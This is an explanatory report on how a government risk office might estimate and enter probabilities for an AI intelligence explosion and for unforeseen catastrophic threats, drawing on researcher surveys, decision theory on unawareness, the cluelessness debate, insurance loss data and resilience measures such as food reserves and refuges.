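Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A similar survey in 2022 had put that date at 2060. When the 2023 survey asked about the full automation of every occupation instead, the forecast did not reach 50 percent until 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, so the 69-year gap shows how much wording can affect forecasts.

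The survey also asked about the argument that an intelligence explosion could occur: once AI did nearly all research, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. About 29 percent of respondents thought the argument was likely to be broadly right, 24 percent put the chances at about even, and 47 percent thought it unlikely. The respondents know a lot about building AI but are not necessarily experts on economic growth, and AI has advanced considerably since they answered.

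Other forecasters expect much faster change. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. The group has since revised its dates more than once. The original version is easy to test because its date is near, and it will be wrong if 2027 ends without automated AI research. But the office would learn little from that about the rest of the century, just as the failure of the 2026 population forecast does not show that every kind of growth will slow down.

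### What to enter in the table

The office can make a defensible entry by defining the trigger as feedback that makes AI progress at least ten times faster, without matching growth in human staff or computing power. It can then split the estimate into three steps:

| Step | Low | High | Main reason for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI becomes able to do nearly all AI research by 2126 | 80 percent | 95 percent | A century is a long time, but war, regulation or an unknown obstacle could intervene |
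| The feedback then exceeds 1 | 25 percent | 70 percent | It appears to be below the threshold now, but it is rising |
| It lasts until progress is ten times faster | 25 percent | 75 percent | Bottlenecks might stop it early |
| All three | 5 percent | 50 percent | |

The second and third percentages are conditional on the earlier steps having happened, so the office can multiply all three. All six inputs are judgments, and the evidence against extreme values is stronger than the evidence for any particular value in between. Entering a value near zero would require confidence that research feedback will stay weak for a hundred years, though the current estimate is already more than half of the threshold. Entering one near 100 percent would repeat von Foerster's mistake of assuming that nothing will interrupt the curve.

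The third step is especially important because a total only slightly above 1 produces a slow acceleration. With a total of 1.2, efficiency would have to improve 100,000-fold before its growth rate rose tenfold, and it has improved 700-fold since 2019. There would be many opportunities for a bottleneck to interrupt the acceleration. With a total of 2, efficiency would have to improve only tenfold for the same increase in growth rate.

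The effect of this range on the risk lines depends on what happens after the trigger. If the staff keep their illustrative figures of a 20 percent chance of a named AI catastrophe after the trigger and a 10 percent chance of an unnamed one, a trigger probability of 5 percent puts 1 percent on the AI line and 0.5 percent on the line for unforeseen threats. A trigger probability of 50 percent puts 10 percent on the AI line and 5 percent on the other. AI catastrophes that do not need an intelligence explosion would add to the AI line in both cases.

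The staff do not need an exact date to estimate the total, because an explosion in 2035 and one in 2065 both fall before 2126. But the timing matters for deciding when to act. If they accept the survey's 2047 as a rough midpoint for machines that can do every task, perhaps half of the trigger's probability falls before about 2050, and possibly more, because companies may automate AI research first.

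## What to record and do when no number can be defended

Staff can break an intelligence explosion into steps and argue about each one, but they cannot do this for unforeseen threats. The published figures for unforeseen threats run from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 30, and they are judgments that nobody has derived from evidence. The office still has to publish an entry for these threats and advise ministers what to do about them.

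### Why a catch-all resists a probability

Probability theory divides 100 percent among all the possibilities, which together are called the state space. Carpenter and colleagues argue that this requires describing the possibilities and keeping them separate, and that analysts cannot yet do this for frontier AI. They contrast this with drug safety, where a new medicine may damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like and can count the cases. Medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary, tests and reporting systems that make such counting possible.

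"A cause not on the list" is a legitimate event in probability theory, just as "not a six" is for a die, so the staff can assign it a probability of 3 percent without breaking any rule. The difficulty is justifying that number and deciding how new evidence should change it.

The philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony described this difficulty in a 1970 essay, *Scientific Inference*. Suppose plankton start dying across several oceans. The staff think the cause is a pollutant with probability 50 percent, warmer water with probability 40 percent and something else with probability 10 percent. They would expect a die-off this fast with probability 20 percent if a pollutant were responsible and 10 percent if warming were. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, multiplies the two probabilities for each cause, giving 0.10 for the pollutant and 0.04 for warming.

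To update the probability of "something else", the staff need the chance that a cause nobody has described would produce such a die-off. If that chance is zero, the probability of "something else" falls from 10 percent to zero. If it is 100 percent, the probability rises to 0.10/0.24, or 42 percent. Either way, the pollutant remains 2.5 times as likely as warming. Shimony was inclined to leave the catch-all hypothesis without a number and compare only the named ones. That works for a diagnosis, but a treasury that wants the total risk needs a number for the catch-all too.

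Economists ran into a related problem with unawareness, the condition of an agent whose state space omits real possibilities. In *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (1998), Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini asked whether the usual model of knowledge could represent such a person. They made three assumptions about somebody who is unaware of a threat X:

1. The person does not know about X, and does not know that they do not know.
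2. The person cannot know that they are unaware of X in particular.
3. The person is also unaware of being unaware of X.

By the second assumption, "this person does not know that they are unaware of X" is true in every state. In the standard model, people know whatever is true in every state, so the person knows this statement. But if the person is unaware of X, then by the third assumption they are also unaware of being unaware of X, and by the first assumption they cannot know the statement. This contradiction means that nobody in the model can be unaware of anything.

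Unlike the person in the theorem, the office's staff know that they are missing something, though not what. The result still helps explain why they cannot represent a monster by adding a state to a standard table, since whoever draws up the table is aware of every state in it. Later models avoid the contradiction by giving each person a smaller state space. This works well for an economist who can see what that person has missed, but nobody can see what the whole of humanity has missed.

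### Updating the table when a threat comes to light

Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule in *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013) for updating probabilities when a new possibility is discovered. In ordinary Bayesian updating, when evidence rules out some possibilities, the relative probabilities of the rest stay the same. Their rule also keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities the same when a new one is added.

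Suppose AI accounts for 50 percent of the total risk, engineered pandemics for 30 percent and nuclear war for 20 percent. If the staff assign 10 percent to a new threat, they multiply each old share by 0.9 and get 45, 27 and 18 percent. They still have to judge the 10 percent themselves, because the rule only rescales the old shares.

The answer also depends on which table they apply the rule to. Suppose the three threats have a combined probability of 10 percent and the new one has a probability of 1 percent.

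| Threat | Before | Rule applied to shares of a fixed total | Rule applied to all outcomes, including survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5 percent | 4.5 percent | 4.95 percent |
| Engineered pandemics | 3 percent | 2.7 percent | 2.97 percent |
| Nuclear war | 2 percent | 1.8 percent | 1.98 percent |
| New threat | Not listed | 1 percent | 1 percent |
| Total | 10 percent | 10 percent | 10.9 percent |

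In the middle column, the estimated risk from AI falls noticeably because somebody discovered an unrelated threat, which is hard to justify. The last column takes most of the new probability from the chance of survival, which is more sensible. An office with a catch-all category can take the 1 percent from there instead. But the discovery is also evidence that the list had gaps, so the staff might reasonably shrink the catch-all by less than 1 point, or not at all.

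In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson (2021) reject any general rule that keeps the probability ratios between old possibilities fixed when a new one is added. In an example from a related article, your partner claims to be working late, but you see them enter your best friend's house and conclude that the two are having an affair. Somebody then suggests something you had never considered, that they might be planning you a surprise party. This explains the visit so well that an affair now seems less likely, relative to an ordinary friendship, than it did before. The ratio between these two old possibilities has changed although you have seen nothing new.

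Something similar could happen with mirror life, which a 2026 conservation scan flagged and which consists of cells built from mirror-image molecules. An analyst who learns that such cells might evade the immune system may also worry more about engineered pathogens in general, but not about nuclear war. The shares might then become 42 percent for AI, 32 for pandemics, 16 for nuclear war and 10 for mirror life, raising the ratio of pandemics to nuclear war from 1.5 to 2.

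Defenders of the rule can split this into two stages, first expanding the list without changing the ratios, then changing them through ordinary learning. But the staff would still not know how much learning the second stage involves. They could keep the old ratios by default and ask, for each discovery, whether it reveals a mechanism that also affects a line already in the table. Steele and Stefánsson think the best anyone can do is describe the possibilities in at least as much detail as their purpose requires, so a discovery that affects no decision may need no revision.

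### Three ways to fill in the line

Suppose the staff write 3 percent for unforeseen threats. They can add a single number to a total and compare it with the cost of a precaution. The number is also easy to criticize, because an opponent who thinks 3 percent is too high has a definite claim to dispute. Anyone choosing between two measures will weigh unforeseen threats somehow, and writing down the weight lets others see it.

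But readers who see the figure beside one based on crater counts cannot tell how little evidence supports it. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, objects that such a number is arbitrary, because the evidence gives no reason to choose it over many others. One analyst might write 1 percent and another 4 percent, with neither able to point to anything the other has overlooked. Critics reply that the objection is only discomfort about committing to a number, but the difference between those two estimates is more than a feeling.

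An interval such as 0.1 to 5 percent makes that disagreement visible. Philosophers call this an imprecise probability and usually interpret it as a set of probabilities that the evidence permits. An interval suits Baum's advice to begin with the decision, because a measure worth taking at both ends of the range usually needs no exact figure.

The ends of the interval can be as arbitrary as a single number, though. Readers also tend to turn an interval back into a single number, and they may choose different ones. Given 0.1 to 5 percent, one reader might take the midpoint, 2.55 percent, while an analyst who thinks in multiples would take the geometric mean, about 0.7 percent. Widening the range doesn't always make it more honest, either. If the staff start with every probability from 0 to 100 percent and every degree of confidence in each, no number of safe years will narrow the range, because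 some starting views will always be held too confidently for the record to change them much.

The third choice is to state that the office gives no probability. This keeps a guess out of the arithmetic and is accurate if the staff have no basis for even a rough range. But the total then covers only named causes, and readers may treat the missing number as zero, as they would a blank line. Refusing to give a number can also hide an opinion. If a staff member would be astonished to learn that the true figure was 40 percent, a statement of complete ignorance withholds information that readers could use.

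| Entry | Useful when | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | Somebody must calculate a total or compare costs | The figure rests on data |
| 0.1 to 5 percent | Staff can agree on limits but not on a value | The truth is near the middle, and cannot lie outside |
| No probability given | Staff cannot defend even rough limits | The risk is zero, or nobody has an opinion |

The office can combine the formats if it keeps their roles separate. For example, it could write, "Named causes: 10 percent. Unforeseen threats: no estimate derived from evidence; staff judgments range from 0.1 to 5 percent. Total if those judgments are right: 10.1 to 15 percent." If a department insists on one number for a calculation, the staff can supply it labeled with the calculation's name, so that nobody later quotes it as the office's estimate of the risk. They should also report the catch-all probability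 at which each decision would change. These thresholds can be more reliable than the estimate because they depend on the measures under consideration, not on what the catch-all contains.

### The dispute over long-term planning

Some philosophers think unawareness creates a worse problem than a missing number, because unforeseen consequences could make a precaution do more harm than good. The argument arose in a debate about longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are especially important in deciding what to do. In his 2021 talk *Unawareness for Longtermists*, the philosopher Joe Roussos pointed out that people are probably unaware of the most important long-run effects of their actions.

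Anthony DiGiovanni developed the argument in a series of posts in 2025 and later reduced it to three premises:

1. To prefer action A to action B on impartial grounds, a person needs a reason to expect that an idealized version of themselves, able to add up every consequence for everyone, would rate A higher.
2. If the person understands the consequences too coarsely, there is no such reason.
3. For any two actions, our understanding of the total consequences is too coarse.

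It follows that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any action to any other, which philosophers call cluelessness. DiGiovanni limits the conclusion to very far-reaching values. People can still follow rules such as honesty, or act from compassion.

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two leading defenders of longtermism, reply that unawareness is no more of an obstacle than ordinary uncertainty, because people always have to decide with incomplete information. DiGiovanni answers that under ordinary uncertainty a person can at least describe the outcomes being traded off. Greaves and MacAskill themselves illustrate the difficulty with a medieval thinker who wanted to improve the far future, and who might have tried to spread Christianity by force and never considered the benefits of science.

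There is no obvious reason why unknown good and bad effects should cancel out exactly, though others suggest they do because nobody knows which way they point. The history of technology might be a reason to expect more bad surprises than good ones, while people's tendency to notice the dangers of acting more than those of doing nothing might be a reason to expect the reverse. Anyone who assumed a perfect balance would also have to abandon that assumption after discovering a single new effect.

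*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* accepts that such questions are difficult but denies that this makes reasonable judgment impossible. People are clueless in DiGiovanni's sense only if they would remain unable to form a reasonable expectation however carefully they investigated, and difficult examples alone do not establish that. This seems right, but it leaves open how much investigation a particular decision needs. Another critic, Richard Ngo, observes that people also lack exact models in everyday life but are not clueless there. For DiGiovanni, people are clueless when the comparison between options changes with arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing details.

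An online competition for replies drew 76 essays in August 2026 (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). In his winning essay, Elliott Thornley argues that even somebody with imprecise probabilities can rule out some choices. Suppose two forecasts are both reasonable. Policy A is worth 10 under the first and 0 under the second, policy B is worth 0 under the first and 10 under the second, and policy C is worth 4 under both. Policy C is not the best under either forecast, and a coin toss between A and B has an expected value of 5 under both, so the person is justified in preferring the toss to C. A ministry might get much the same result by dividing its budget between A and B.

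Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, found the argument neat but thought it gave A and B only weak support, since either could look terrible under the other forecast. Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, criticized a common rule that counts A as better only if it does better under every permitted probability. Under this rule, one extreme probability can block a verdict that all the others support. He proposed degrees of preference instead. One of his formulas divides the distance between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. If A is worth 2 to 10 and B is worth 1 to 5, the result is (6 − 3)/(4 + 2), or 0.5 in favor of A. Clifton doubted that anyone could estimate the ends of the ranges precisely enough to use this formula.

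The competition did not significantly change the judges' minds, and they withheld a further prize of up to $50,000. This outcome is only weak evidence that the argument is sound, because DiGiovanni was one of the three judges.

The office's task is much narrower than the one in DiGiovanni's first premise. It has to reduce the chance of catastrophe by 2126, not work out whether humanity's survival would be good for the whole universe over billions of years. This removes many, but not all, of the unknown consequences. A research program meant to prevent engineered pandemics could teach somebody how to cause one well before 2126. The staff therefore still need to ask how each measure might increase the risk it is supposed to reduce.

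### Hansson's tests for mere possibilities

Almost anything might have a disastrous effect that nobody has foreseen, and an office that took every such possibility seriously could not recommend anything. In *Decision Making Under Great Uncertainty* (1996), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offered four considerations for deciding which of these possibilities deserve attention.

The first is asymmetry. A new bridge between Sweden and Denmark might lead to a nuclear war through some unforeseeable chain of events, but so might a decision not to build it. Introducing a new species of earthworm, by contrast, brings more unknown effects than leaving the soil alone. Hansson treats asymmetry as necessary but not sufficient. In later work he divided it into two questions: whether the action could just as easily prevent the harm as cause it, and whether the alternatives carry equally serious unknown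 dangers.

The second consideration is novelty, since unknown effects come mainly from untested things. The third is whether the effects are limited in space and time. Finally, Hansson asks whether the action disturbs a complex system in balance, such as the atmosphere, which people might be unable to restore.

| Action | More unknowns than the alternative | New | Effects without clear limits | Disturbs a system in balance |
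|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build an ordinary bridge | No | No | No | No |
| Run a particle collider | Yes | Only if nature has produced no such collisions | Yes | No |
| Release a long-lived gas, such as CFCs in 1930 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Release a mirror-image microbe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The tests, like Klinke and Renn's Pandora's Box class, could have singled out CFCs before anyone suspected a mechanism, but they could also have singled out many harmless gases. Some answers depend on how something is described, since a new AI system might count as one more computer program or as the first of its kind. Because the tests compare actions, they don't help with a natural process that nobody has noticed or a technology that another country is developing in secret.

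The office can use these four tests to decide where to demand more investigation. An action that raises concern on all four should probably start on a small scale and in a reversible form. An action that fails the asymmetry test needs no special treatment, however alarming the story about it.

### What insurers could and could not price

Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, so they have a strong reason to find what others have missed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) compares how they priced the risks of cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism. Its main measure is the loss ratio, the claims an insurer pays divided by the premiums it earns. Insurers usually aim for 40 to 60 percent, and a ratio above 90 percent suggests that they charged too little or had unexpectedly high claims.

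Trout concludes that insurers priced known unknowns competently. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost them about $3 billion, yet the loss ratio for cyber insurance that year was only 32.4 percent. Life insurers fared fairly well during Covid-19 because they already modeled epidemics and held capital against them.

Other insurers lost money from consequences they had not foreseen. Lockdowns caused heavy losses on policies that compensate firms for interrupted business. Some insurers thought their policies excluded pandemics, but courts ruled that the wording did not. Criminals exploited the sudden move to remote work, and loss ratios on cyber policies rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Afterward, the price of each dollar of coverage at Chicago's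 O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold.

The evidence is thinner than this contrast suggests. Trout examines only four cases, which were not randomly chosen, and works for a company that insures AI risks. Risks are also easy to label "known" or "unknown" in hindsight, according to whether insurers priced them well. Terrorism was a known hazard long before 2001, and earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so insurers had either dismissed it or underestimated its possible scale. The cyber figures also omit some of the damage from NotPetya, because the drug company Merck claimed its losses under property policies.

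Whether Trout's nuclear example shows that insurers were more accurate than the government depends on what counts as an accident. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years, whereas the government's Reactor Safety Study had estimated once in 20,000. Trout cites a later analysis that found the insurers more accurate. But if only the three well-known core melts count, the insurers' figure was more than 12 times too high and the government's was 4 times too low. The insurers' figure is closer only if the true rate is above about one in 2,800, as it might be for older reactors or for partial damage. Premiums also cover expenses and profit, so they overstate the risk an insurer expects.

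Even with these doubts, the cases give the office little reason to think a professional underwriter could supply its missing number. They also show how a firm can survive a risk it has failed to price. Nuclear and cyber policies cap what the insurer will pay, so a surprise cannot cost more than the cap under any one policy, whatever causes it. Even the cyber insurers with the worst losses from 2015 to 2017 typically recovered within a year or two. Humanity has no policy limit and cannot recover from extinction, but it can build some similar protections, which work without a correct list of causes.

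### Protection without a named threat

These measures act on what happens to people, not on the original cause. Nathaniel Cooke explains that, according to disaster researchers, a disaster depends partly on people's capacity to cope and the quality of the response, as well as on the hazard itself. A village with skilled builders and a granary is safer from an earthquake and from most other events that could knock down its houses.

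| Measure | What it helps with | Where it fails | How it could do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food reserves | Any loss of harvests or trade | A threat that kills directly, or outlasts the store | Buying the stocks raises food prices |
| Refuges | Disease, fallout, social collapse | A threat that makes the whole planet uninhabitable | Leaders who expect to survive take more risks |
| Safety margins | Loads and failures that designers did not expect | A threat far outside the design range | Operators use up the margin to save money |
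| Monitoring | Slow damage to a system people depend on | A threat too fast for any response | Silence creates false confidence |
| Slower deployment | Side effects of new technology | Natural threats, and rivals who do not slow down | Useful protections arrive late |

Food reserves are the easiest to understand, but their size is limited in practice. At 0.6 kilograms of grain a day, 8.3 billion people would need about 1.8 billion tonnes a year, roughly two-thirds of the world's annual cereal harvest. A reserve could therefore feed people through a bad season, or while they set up other ways of producing food, but it could hardly last through a decade without sunlight.

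Refuges, such as isolated islands with their own supplies, protect far fewer people. They are meant to keep alive a group large enough to rebuild. A refuge could prevent extinction while barely lowering the death toll, so an office that counted expected deaths would value refuges much less than one that counted existential catastrophes.

The case for safety margins comes partly from the sociologist Charles Perrow. His Normal Accident Theory holds that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts affect one another in many ways and respond too fast for anyone to intervene. Operators cannot anticipate every combination of failures, but designers can add buffers and delays so that one failure does not immediately cause the next. Critics find the theory vague and hard to test, and its claim of inevitability may discourage useful improvements. Cooke also notes that safety features can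 backfire, because each one adds a part that may fail unexpectedly and managers sometimes respond by working faster.

The office can sometimes estimate how much risk slower deployment adds. Suppose a new technology would cut the risk from engineered pandemics from 3 to 2 percent a century. Each year of delay then adds about 0.01 percentage points of risk, and a five-year delay adds 0.05. The delay is worthwhile if the extra testing lowers the technology's own risk by more than 0.05 points. Most of what testing would uncover is unforeseen by definition, so the staff must still make a judgment about the catch-all, but they only have to compare it with 0.05 points.

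### A choice that depends on the catch-all

Suppose ministers can afford one of two programs. The specific program screens orders for synthetic DNA and would cut the 3 percent risk from engineered pandemics by a tenth, or 0.3 percentage points. The general program pays for food reserves and refuges. It would cut the 10 percent risk from all named causes by a fiftieth, or 0.2 points, and the risk from unforeseen threats by a twentieth. If *r* is the catch-all in percent, the general program is better only when

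0.2 + 0.05*r* > 0.3, which means *r* > 2 percent.

The staff no longer have to decide what *r* is, only whether it is above 2 percent. At Ord's 1 in 30 the general program wins, and at Pamlin and Armstrong's 0.1 percent the specific one does. An interval of 0.1 to 5 percent gives no verdict. The threshold also depends on how well reserves and refuges would work against dangers that nobody can describe:

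| Share of the unforeseen risk that the general program removes | Catch-all needed for it to win |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | Above 1 percent |
| 5 percent | Above 2 percent |
| 2 percent | Above 5 percent |
| 1 percent | Above 10 percent |

The threshold also depends on side effects. If refuges made leaders a little more reckless and so added 0.1 points to the named risks, the threshold in the second row would rise from 2 to 4 percent.

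Ministers may be able to avoid the choice altogether. The first part of a budget often does the most good, because officials start with the cheapest and most effective steps. Suppose half the money buys 70 percent of either program's benefit. Funding half of each, and ignoring any overlap between them, would remove

0.7 × 0.3 + 0.7 × (0.2 + 0.05*r*) = 0.35 + 0.035*r* points.

That is more than the specific program's 0.3 points even if *r* is zero, and more than the general program's 0.2 + 0.05*r* as long as *r* is below 10 percent. The mixture is therefore the best of the three options for any *r* from 0.1 to 5 percent, so staff whose estimates of the catch-all differ by a factor of 50 can still sign the same recommendation.
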